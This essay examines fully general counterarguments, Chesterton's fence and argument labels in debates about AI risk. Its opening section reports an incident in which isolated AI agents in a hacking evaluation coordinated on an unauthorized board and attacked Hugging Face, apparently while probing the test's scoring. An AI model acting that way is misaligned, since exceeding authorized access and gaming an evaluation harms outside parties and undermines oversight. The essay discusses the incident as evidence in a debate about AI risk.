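In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

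OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the company's response to the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

A commenter on the Mechanize essay complained that when researchers demonstrate dangerous behavior, people dismiss it as something the researchers induced or as a toy example. The attack on Hugging Face answers this common objection, because Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. The agents' assignment explains why they were hacking, but not why they attacked a target without permission.

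The incident is weaker evidence for the book's theory. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. That resembles reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score in ways its makers did not intend. Barnett and his co-authors had listed reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because it already had precedents. They can consistently accept the attack as evidence of a serious danger while denying that it shows alien motives or a wish to kill anyone. But if they said that only an attempt to kill people counts as evidence, they would be asking for more than they did in November 2025, and the charge against them would be much stronger.

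The evidence for their claim about fixing problems as they arise is also mixed. OpenAI eventually contained the agents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model. But OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, and a more capable system might do far more damage in that time. A better test would be whether similar incidents become rarer and less serious as models improve.

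The political reactions were different. Lieu cited the attack when he introduced his bill and called the legislation urgent. Altman met officials and lawmakers in Washington, and when reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he said "not really". He was open to mandatory pre-release testing and said independent federal auditing made a lot of sense. He would not use the word "deceleration", but said developers need to pace AI as it becomes more capable. Mowshowitz was surprised that people hadn't asked Altman more about the attack, and said he would have had many questions.

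Advocates have to keep their standard fixed too. If the attack counts as evidence that developers are losing control, a long period in which more capable agents stay within their limits should count as evidence that developers are regaining it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give less weight to friendliness from a chatbot that knows what its makers want to hear. They would have a harder time discounting agents that had a real chance to break into another company's systems, stood to gain from it and did not try.

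## Fully general counterarguments: objections that fit any conclusion

Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this skepticism evenhandedly, including to herself, but she replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

*Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses fully general counterarguments. Yudkowsky worried that people who learn about biases can use that knowledge against whatever they already dislike, and he cited experiments in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this. He also described an acquaintance who learned that experts are overconfident and decided to assume that things would continue as they had in the past. The man then made a complicated and very doubtful extrapolation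 of his own, apparently forgetting that he could be overconfident too.

Yudkowsky once told a man about "sophisticated arguers", people who use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man didn't like, the man accused him of being one. He shook his head and sighed, without pointing out a flaw in the argument. He could have made the same accusation against any clever person, whether they were right or wrong, and it would have fit cleverer people even better.

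Yudkowsky changed his next lecture on biases, spending thirty minutes on how people use such knowledge against their opponents. He gives a similar warning in *The Bottom Line*, an essay about choosing a conclusion and then looking for arguments to support it. A driver who dreads the cost of new brakes may look for reasons why a squealing car needs no repair, but those reasons won't help the car stop. Yudkowsky meant this as a caution about one's own thinking. A reader who used it against other people could dismiss any argument by saying that its author had chosen the conclusion in advance.

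### Objections that carry no information

An objection is evidence against a claim only if critics are more likely to be able to raise it when the claim is false than when it is true. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true. If critics are equally likely to be able to raise the objection either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

Now suppose critics could raise the objection 30% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

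The word "available" needs some care, because a critic can always say something. Anyone can say "you've made a mistake" about any calculation, so the remark alone tells us almost nothing. But a critic can truthfully say "you added 17 and 25 and got 52" only if the calculation contains that mistake. A vague objection often becomes informative when the critic points to a specific detail that the argument might not have contained.

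*List of Fully General Counterarguments* points out that people can use a fully general counterargument without noticing. Its first entry is the thought that one's opponent is a clever arguer whom one has no chance of beating. This may be sensible humility when a stranger is selling something, but a person who thinks it whenever they are losing an argument can never learn from anyone cleverer than themselves.

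### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because God is the greatest being anyone can conceive of and a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. If there is no such island, Anselm's argument contains an error, even if nobody can say where. That error would not mean that God doesn't exist.

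Gaunilo had to find an absurd conclusion that Anselm's own steps led to, and he could not have found one if Anselm's reasoning had been sound. His method is therefore not a fully general counterargument, though it may look like one because anyone can try it on any argument.

Gaunilo's method is also the best way to expose a fully general counterargument. Such an argument proves too much because it would refute true claims as well as false ones. Yudkowsky could have asked the man who sighed at him whether a clever person who argues that the earth is round must also be wrong.

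Some general objections are valid. "Extrapolations often fail" applies to every extrapolation. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a trend will continue, then learns that only 60% of similar trends did. They should lower their estimate to about 60%, unless they know something special about this trend. The objection corrects their starting estimate but doesn't show that this trend will stop, and it applies just as much to the critic's own forecasts.

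The record of failed doomsday predictions can also be cited against any new prediction of catastrophe. Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares list catastrophic risks that people ignored, such as leaded petrol. He answers that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population disaster to the Y2K bug. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

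One reply to this objection is that nobody could ever see a prediction of extinction come true, so every generation would find that all past predictions had failed. Bentham's Bulldog answers it in a footnote to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. Someone who has suspected every day for 27 years that their food is poisoned could never have observed their own death either, but their survival is still good evidence against the suspicion. If each day's food had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them, they would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting that long. It seems about right to conclude, as Bentham's Bulldog does, that past failures should make people more skeptical of doom without leading them to dismiss it, since AI differs from earlier threats.

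### Multiplying stages

If an event requires six steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the event has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. With twelve such steps, the probability is about 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but people can divide almost any event into more steps, and they hesitate to give any single step a probability like 98%. Someone who keeps adding steps can therefore make nearly anything look unlikely.

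Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought.

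Yudkowsky identifies three errors in this kind of multi-stage reasoning. People do not change their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give middling probabilities to everything. He also warns that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more steps, and he advises against ever reasoning this way. The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is more cautious and calls the fallacy "purported".

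Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine the world after several surprising successes, but he still thought the method was useful. Businesses use it to estimate how many people who see an offer will buy, and he says this works much better than guessing the final number directly. The comparison is limited because a business can count how many customers got through each stage last month, while nobody has such records for cryonics or an AI catastrophe.

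Bentham's Bulldog expected the same accusation when he multiplied the probabilities of five steps to get his 2.6% risk of doom. He said he had conditioned each probability on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's. A candidate who wins the early stages will probably win the later ones too, but if ordinary training fails to make AI safe, it doesn't follow that better methods will fail or that a hostile AI will win. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should.

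In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms suggests combining the two steps about alignment, ordinary training and better methods, into a single step with a 91% chance of success. This would leave the answer unchanged, because if ordinary training fails 30% of the time, and better methods fail in 30% of those cases, both fail 9% of the time. The issue is therefore whether better methods would still have a 70% chance of working once ordinary training had failed, rather than the number of steps in itself.

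Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a two-thirds chance of being easy and a one-third chance of being hard. The two methods then have these chances of working:

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Overall, before either is tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 20% | 70% |
| Better methods | 90% | 30% | 70% |

Before anyone tries them, ordinary training and better methods each look 70% likely to work. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard. The chance that it is easy falls from two thirds to one ninth, and the chance that better methods will work falls to about 37%. Using 37% instead of 70% raises Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the chance of doom from 2.6% to about 5.5%.

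The 70% figure alone doesn't show whether Bentham's Bulldog already allowed for this. But his reasons for thinking that better methods would work include shaping the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, and at that point in the calculation, this kind of training has already failed. Harms calls this double counting, and he seems to be right. A commenter persuaded Harms that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF", which strictly means training on human feedback, as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. If anything, this broader meaning increases the overlap between the two steps.

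Harms also says the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster. People could misuse an obedient superintelligence, a single rogue system could defeat many safe ones, or humans could gradually lose influence to AI without any takeover. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates the risk from causes other than misalignment at about 8%, so leaving misuse out of the 2.6% is not an error. The rogue system is a better objection because it is a case of misalignment.

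But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes to disaster can mislead people too. Ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, give a total chance of about 65%. A pessimist who is uncomfortable assigning any route less than 10% can therefore make almost any disaster look likely by thinking of enough routes.

Harms himself uses the method he criticizes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 60% chance that a near miss would lead people to shut dangerous AI down in time. Harms replies that the AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, all five together have about a one-in-three chance. But people who had just united and won a fight against an AI would probably be more than 80% likely to keep it banned, so his total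 may be too low for the reason he gives elsewhere. So far, the attack on Hugging Face has led to a bill in Congress but no ban. Bentham's Bulldog was expecting something worse than Chernobyl, though, so the lack of a ban is only weak evidence against him.

One of his footnotes is much easier to fault. He imagines someone who finds these questions too hard and assigns 50% to each of the five steps, which makes the risk about 3%. Harms prefers to ask only two questions, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether it will turn out fine if they do. At 50% each, the risk is 25%. With ten steps, it would be 0.1%. All three answers come from the same ignorance about AI and differ only because of how many steps someone wrote down.

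People also use the label against pessimists. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir and Simplicia. Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI becomes too strong for people to correct, and that developers will not get them all right on the first attempt. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If the 24 problems are independent and developers have a 95% chance of solving each, they have a 29% chance of solving them all. To have a 90% chance overall, they would need about 99.6% on each, which sounds wildly overconfident. She says similar reasoning would show that nobody could build a program that makes enjoyable pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds and color combinations all right.

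Doomimir calls this a stupid question and doesn't answer it. He could have replied that developers didn't get image generators right on the first attempt either, but could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. That difference in harm is relevant, but it doesn't show that the 24 problems are independent.

One commenter suggests looking at developers' records instead. A team that keeps discovering problems only after they occur will probably miss the next one too, while a team that has anticipated every problem so far deserves somewhat more trust. The commenter also thinks people on LessWrong have too often relied on the name "multiple stage fallacy" without looking for the actual mistake in an argument.

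### Counting arguments

Some arguments for doom rely on the number of possible minds. The bold reading of the orthogonality thesis, for example, treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this with a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible proteins, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does; some put the odds at one in 10⁷⁷.

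This argument treats evolution as if it picked proteins at random. Mutations are random, but organisms with useful ones leave more descendants, so later changes start from something that already works. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% similar, so changing one into the other is far easier than making either from scratch.

Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They note that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges answers that nearly all of these are nonsense no sensible program would produce. The argument proves too much because it would also rule out a phone's autocorrect, which has far too many possible outputs to check one by one but works because it doesn't check them.

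Gyges says MIRI's case for doom has always depended on counting arguments, and quotes a LessWrong page by Yudkowsky on the orthogonality thesis. According to the page, if minds can be a million bits long, any claim that "some mind has property P" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. Yudkowsky calls this "an exceptionally generic sort of argument" because it applies to any property. But the argument supports only claims about what is possible, and it supports "some mind is kind to people" equally well.

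Gyges has better evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges thinks only a random draw from an enormous space could justify this claim about likelihood.

Harms points to a different argument, from the book's online resources. An AI trained to paint a barn red may have come to like bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks instead of caring about red barns. Any of these motives would lead it to paint the barn during training, but a much more capable AI might act on them in very different ways. The argument considers only motives that would have produced the rewarded behavior, not all possible minds.

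A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's review mentions an experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past it toward the top right corner. It had learned a goal that worked about as well in training as the intended one, rather than a random goal. This explanation also fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than a randomly chosen goal does, since their main goal seems to have been to understand their test's scoring program.

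The comparison with autocorrect only partly applies to the barn argument. Users notice when autocorrect suggests the wrong word, and developers can fix it, but developers get no such warning if two motives produce the same behavior in every test. Yet, as Simplicia points out in the dialogue, the number of possible motives doesn't show how likely each one is. An astronomical number of functions fit any set of training data, and nearly all of them give useless outputs on new inputs, but trained networks often work well on new inputs because training favors simple functions.

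Theorists formalize this preference for simplicity by giving a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as one 30-bit program. But simple goals aren't always good ones. For example, "go to the top right" may well be simpler than "find the cheese".

The dispute is therefore about which goals training favors. Gyges is optimistic because AI systems learn from human writing and each new system resembles earlier ones that people can study. He thinks that as long as the steps are small, things will go very wrong only if developers badly misjudge how far they have gone or how well they understand their systems. Bentham's Bulldog expects training in many different environments to make an AI's friendliness carry over to new ones.

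Harms doubts that developers can prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet. He imagines a human mind, copied into a computer, that has altered itself to want only to earn money by doing accounts. He says almost nothing in a language model's training concerns such a being.

Gyges admits that incautious developers could cause doom, so he is not claiming that AI is safe. Harms has good reason to expect that training will sometimes produce the wrong goal. To justify "vanishingly unlikely", he would need to show that training almost always does so, and that such mistakes are nearly always fatal.

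### Explaining beliefs by motives

Another way to avoid answering an argument is to explain why someone made it. People say that "doomers" want to feel important and that optimists want to make money. The writer C. S. Lewis named this habit "Bulverism" in the 1940s, after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver realizes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain what led them to their mistake.

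Lewis thought that people should show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. If a man says he has a large balance at the bank, people have to check his sums, rather than study his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, because they may then help explain the mistake.

Someone can suggest a motive for every position in the AI debate. A company employee who warns of extinction can be accused of advertising the product's power, and one who denies the danger can be accused of protecting sales. Outsiders can be accused of wanting attention if they warn people, or of wanting to stay comfortable if they reassure them. Shariatmadari adds that readers of the book have "every incentive to disbelieve" its arguments. Critics could offer some such explanation whoever is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

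Evidence of bias matters when people rely on someone's judgment and can't check the reasons for it. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and an honest expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the claim's probability to 50%. If the expert's employer rewards endorsements so generously that the expert would endorse the claim 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the endorsement raises the probability only to 21%.

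Someone who learns about the reward should therefore return almost to their original estimate. They have no reason to go below 20%, because the employer's money doesn't make the claim false. If the expert also supplies a proof, they can check the proof and ignore the employer.

Someone who accuses an opponent of bias needs evidence other than the disagreement itself. Otherwise, each side can reason that it is right and that something must be distorting the other's judgment. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that people's usual grounds for dismissing opponents as biased are weaker than they suppose, partly because people are poor at noticing their own biases. Feeling unbiased is therefore not evidence that only the other side is biased. Payments to the opponent, or a record of forecasts that always err in the same direction,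 would be much better evidence.

In his remark about motivated skeptics, Yudkowsky hinted that Kaufman was biased but offered no evidence. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before doing the calculation what probability would persuade him to sign up. He says he would have signed up if the result had been high enough. Setting the threshold in advance was a good precaution because he could not move it after seeing the result. This makes the hint about his motives look unfair, though it doesn't show that his probabilities were right.

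Harms makes a related complaint about reviewers who criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for being too confident. He calls this criticism an ad hominem that has no bearing on the book's thesis. He is right about the arguments in the book, which readers can assess without knowing how sure the authors are. But he also says the authors are pessimistic because they spent many years looking for solutions and found none. Readers can't repeat that search, so if they give it any weight, they are relying on the authors' judgment, which makes Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology relevant.

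The same applies to the people Bentham's Bulldog cites on the other side. They include "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, most of whom put the risk of doom below 1%. He admits that these forecasters hugely underestimated progress in AI.

### Using the label on any objection

People can call almost any objection a fully general counterargument by describing it vaguely enough. Harms's complaint about double counting becomes "he says the numbers are wrong", which people can say about any calculation. A comment under *List of Fully General Counterarguments* describes an exchange in which such accusations replaced the original subject. Someone told the commenter that he was just repeating the other side's talking points, and he replied that this was a fully general counterargument. The other person then linked to the list and said that the commenter's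 reply was probably one too.

To avoid this, the accuser should name a true claim, preferably one the other person accepts, and show that the same objection would work equally well against it. The commenter could have said that "vaccines prevent measles" is also a talking point. The other person would then have had to say what was wrong with these particular talking points, for example that one relied on a figure its source had since withdrawn, which both of them could have checked.

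## Chesterton's fence: who must explain what before changing it

In *The Thing*, Chesterton imagines a fence or gate across a road. A modern reformer doesn't see the use of it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses to let him and tells him to go away and think. Once the first man can explain the fence's use, the second may let him destroy it.

Both men are reformers, and the second might be happy to see the fence go. He objects only to the reason he has heard, because "I don't see the use of this" describes what the speaker knows and says very little about the fence. His argument has four steps:

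1. Somebody put the fence there. It did not grow, and, as Chesterton points out, sleepwalkers did not build it.
2. People seldom go to that much trouble without a reason.
3. A reformer who doesn't know the reason can't judge whether it was a good one or whether it still holds.
4. The reformer should therefore find out before removing the fence.

Unlike the other labels, which accuse someone of arguing badly, Chesterton's fence is a principle that requires only an explanation of why something exists before it is changed. Suppose a hospital manager wants to abolish a rule that two nurses must check every dose of a certain drug. If she doesn't know why the rule exists, a colleague can fairly cite Chesterton's fence. If she explains that nurses used to mix the drug by hand and now receive it in sealed doses, she has met the requirement. He may still think she is wrong, perhaps because a nurse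 can pick up the wrong sealed dose, but he then has to argue that this risk justifies keeping the rule.

People often invoke Chesterton's fence when nobody has broken its rule. Most reformers know what an arrangement is for and want to remove it because they dislike what it does. Opponents of slavery, for example, knew that it made slaveholders rich.

### Testing the steps

The first step, discovering the builder's reasons, fails for the many customs that grew up gradually without a designer. These customs may still be useful. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage common resources and found that many of their customs worked well even though they looked senseless to outsiders. A reformer who meets such a custom should ask what it does now.

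Some people extend the rule to cases where nobody can name any benefit, because there may be one that nobody has noticed. No reformer could satisfy this demand, since any explanation might be incomplete. In this form, the rule is a fully general counterargument to any change.

The second step is a good guess, but it is sometimes wrong. Tulkens (2026), in *From Chesterton's fence to Chesterton's gap*, describes a rite of passage for programmers, who find baffling code, rewrite it, break the product and then realize that the original author had a good reason. He adds that sometimes the new version is better. Another programmer reported that strange code at their last job was usually there because nobody had thought about it, or because it was old and something better had since come along.

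The third step is sound but incomplete, because an arrangement can acquire a second purpose later. For example, a partition wall that originally held nothing up may carry part of the floor above after the house settles. Someone who correctly explains that the builder only wanted to divide a room can still bring down the ceiling by removing the wall.

The rule is most useful for precautions, because a precaution that works can look like a waste of money. If nobody breaks into a house with good locks, the owner may conclude that the locks are unnecessary. Shariatmadari counted the Y2K bug among the catastrophes that never came, but programmers had worked hard to fix it beforehand. Someone who knows only that nothing happened can't tell whether the danger was imaginary or the precaution worked.

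The fourth step leaves out the burdens involved. A fence takes up space and needs repairs, a rule takes up people's attention, and finding out why either exists takes time. Like any other precaution, an inquiry is worth the effort only if the loss it might prevent is likely or large enough. When removing a rule could do only minor damage, it may make more sense to remove it and see what happens.

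Removing something can also be the quickest way to learn what it was for. In an ablation, AI researchers take out one part of a system and measure what gets worse. They can then put the part back. This method is much less attractive when the first sign of a mistake may be irreparable damage.

### The meta-fence and the missing fence

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong applied Chesterton's fence to itself and called the result "Chesterton's meta-fence". He observed that democratic market economies regularly remove old arrangements without fully understanding them, and that this practice is well established and has a decent record. By Chesterton's own reasoning, nobody should interfere with the practice unless they fully understand it.

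This is partly a joke, but it includes a factual claim about how removals usually turn out. One example discussed was Britain's National Health Service, which basically worked even though its supporters and opponents both made predictions that proved badly wrong, including that it would reduce the overall cost of medicine. Critics replied that the people who made this change largely understood what they were replacing. The same is true of the vote, which Britain extended in stages between 1832 and 1928 while both sides argued at length about why the old limits existed. If most successful reforms were like these, their record supports Chesterton's rule.

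Armstrong admitted that his evidence was informal. He also pointed out that useful fences tend to have more defenders, so the ones that come down easily are more likely to be useless. This helps explain the good record, but it also means, as he conceded, that the record may not apply to major fences that nobody has yet touched.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, applied the rule in reverse. In his version, a reformer finds a place where a fence once stood, blames all our problems on its removal, and wants to put it back. Crawford says the reformer must first learn what problems the fence caused. Then it may make sense to rebuild it, or to plant a hedgerow or put up a sign instead.

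People who long for the close communities of the past are an example. Those communities gave their members company and help, but members also watched each other's private lives, and some left for the city as soon as they could. Someone who knows this might look for a community that people can easily leave.

Tulkens describes a related mistake he calls "Chesterton's gap". Someone walks through a field, wonders why nobody has built a fence there, and builds one without asking. In software, an earlier programmer may have considered a feature and rejected it for good reasons without writing them down. But a gap is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than a fence is, because somebody built the fence, while the field may be empty because nobody thought about it.

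### What the fence is in AI policy

People who fear advanced AI can say that the fence is human control over important decisions. They can argue that people have always run governments, armies and companies, so anyone who wants to hand these over to machines should first explain what human control does. One answer is that citizens can persuade, dismiss or punish a human official. Nobody invented this arrangement, and companies and governments can remove it one task at a time without anyone deciding to give up control. There may therefore be no moment at which a reformer has to explain what it is for.

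Their opponents can say that the fence is the freedom to develop technology without asking permission, which would make the regulator the reckless reformer. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who supports this freedom, calls it "permissionless innovation". In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach to policy. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* credits permissionless innovation with making American technology the envy of the world, and treats it as one side of a bargain that AI regulation would break.

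Opponents of regulation can also use the argument about gaps. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that laws for new technology are sometimes sensible, but says the instinct to legislate is more often stronger than the case for it. A lawmaker makes Tulkens's mistake by seeing no rule for AI and writing one without asking why there was none.

Each side can give the explanation the other demands. Supporters of regulation can explain that freedom from prior permission lets people try many things cheaply, that most of their mistakes are small, and that officials can't foresee which experiments will succeed. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer argues for this freedom by pointing out that ships would be safest if their captains never left port. Supporters of regulation can understand all this and still argue that superintelligence is different because one mistake could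 kill everyone. Opponents can explain why human control matters and then argue that AI tools will leave people in charge. Chesterton's fence can't resolve the disagreement that remains after both sides have given their explanations.

The law doesn't settle which arrangement came first, either. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) describes two rival approaches, one protective and one permissive, that emerged over time as governments began to regulate innovative industries. A company generally needs approval before it sells a new drug, but not before it releases a new word processor. Much of the debate is about whether AI is more like the drug or the word processor, so anyone who calls one approach "the existing arrangement" has assumed an answer. The same problem arises when people argue over who bears the burden of proof.

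Perhaps for this reason, clear uses of the label in disputes about AI are hard to find. LessWrong's tag page *Chesterton's Fence* lists fourteen posts from 2012 to May 2024. The only one with AI in its title is Scott Alexander's *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* (2017), an April Fools' Day imitation of Chesterton that he presented as a newly discovered manuscript.

AI came up briefly in the discussion of Armstrong's meta-fence. One commenter thought that when people are seriously considering removing a fence, warnings of social collapse are almost always false, and that the same probably applies to warnings that building AGI without enormous care about its goals will destroy the world. Someone replied that people have more experience of taking down fences than of programming an AGI's goals. This is a good reply because having survived one kind of change is little evidence that we would survive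 a very different kind. It also applies regardless of which side is defending the fence.

### An illustration: Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause illustrates how the rule applies when everyone knows why a fence is there. It is not an example of someone using the label.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have those safeguards ready in time. The third version of the policy dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions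 to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Anthropic made the pledge itself and could say what it was for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had wanted to force itself to develop safeguards and to encourage competitors to do the same. It had also hoped to build agreement about when models become dangerous, and expected that governments would eventually help with safeguards too difficult for one company. Chesterton's rule is aimed at a reformer who doesn't know why the fence was built, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's change. A critic has to argue that the old purposes still justify the pledge.

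Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The policy did much less to create agreement about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Governments have also acted slowly, and some of the later safeguards may be beyond any single company, since a RAND report calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

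These are reasons to doubt that the pledge was working, but agreement about the danger is still needed. Williams and Freund point out that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. If so, the lack of agreement was a reason to keep the pledge.

Williams and Freund also give the best argument on the other side. Crossing a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed one. The pledge was meant to draw attention to danger, but it might have encouraged the company to play it down. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they concluded that it is better to be honest about this than to leave a promise in place that the company wouldn't follow.

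Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier policy already allowed for it. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued instead that policies like this depended on leading to regulation, which is now extremely unlikely. Another complained that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If that is right, the fence Anthropic removed was much weaker than people believed.

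But people did believe the pledge was there, and some relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken them. Like the partition wall, the pledge may have supported more than its builder intended, which a list of its original purposes would not include.

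In November 2026, Anthropic pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says developers need to slow down enough to navigate safely.

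The delay only slightly weakens the claim that slowing down alone would harm a company too much, because waiting for safeguards that don't yet exist could take far longer than six weeks. It is also a poor substitute for the pledge, because Anthropic chose this delay and a pledge matters most when a company would rather carry on.

Under Crawford's version of the rule, anyone who wants the pledge back has to explain how a new one would avoid the old one's problems. Amodei's latest proposal might do this. He suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. If lawmakers made the wait compulsory, it would bind competitors too. But somebody would still have to decide which models are significantly more powerful, and Anthropic found it very hard to tell when a model had crossed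 its old thresholds.

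## The case for and against arguing with labels

Critics can always put an objection in plain words, so the labels are only a convenience. For example, people can question Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge without mentioning Chesterton. Arthur Schopenhauer thought such labels would be a great convenience, and wished that every dishonest trick in argument had a short name so that people could reproach anyone who used it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes this wish in *Why Fallacies Don't Exist* and replies that real life is messier.

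### The case for labels

Defenders of labels conclude that people argue better with them than without them. They rely on three premises.

1. Some faults are hard to see until somebody names them.

Yudkowsky argues in his essay *Logical Rudeness* that people often avoid changing their minds by changing the subject, and that it can be hard to point to an outright fallacy when they do. In an example from the LessWrong wiki entry of the same name, someone says that X is true because of Y. After an opponent goes to great trouble to show that Y is false, the person says that Y doesn't really matter, because the real reason for X is Z. Neither statement contains an error in logic, but an opponent who has a name for this switch can object to it before starting work on Z.

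A reader of *The Fallacy Fallacy*, a shorter version of Boudry's essay published in Persuasion, defended the reminder that correlation is not causation. Studies find that children do better when their parents have what psychologists call an "authoritative" style, and news reports imply that the parenting caused the success. But easygoing children may be easier to raise this way, or genes may explain both. The reader thought people easily forget these possibilities.

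Labels can also make people see faults that aren't there. Boudry used to ask his students to look for fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. He says they began to see them everywhere and used labels instead of discussing the arguments, and that most of their examples did not hold up on closer inspection. He eventually dropped the assignment. This is only one teacher's recollection, and students assigned to find fallacies have a reason to find some. Even so, a label only identifies a possible fault, and people still have to check whether the argument has it.

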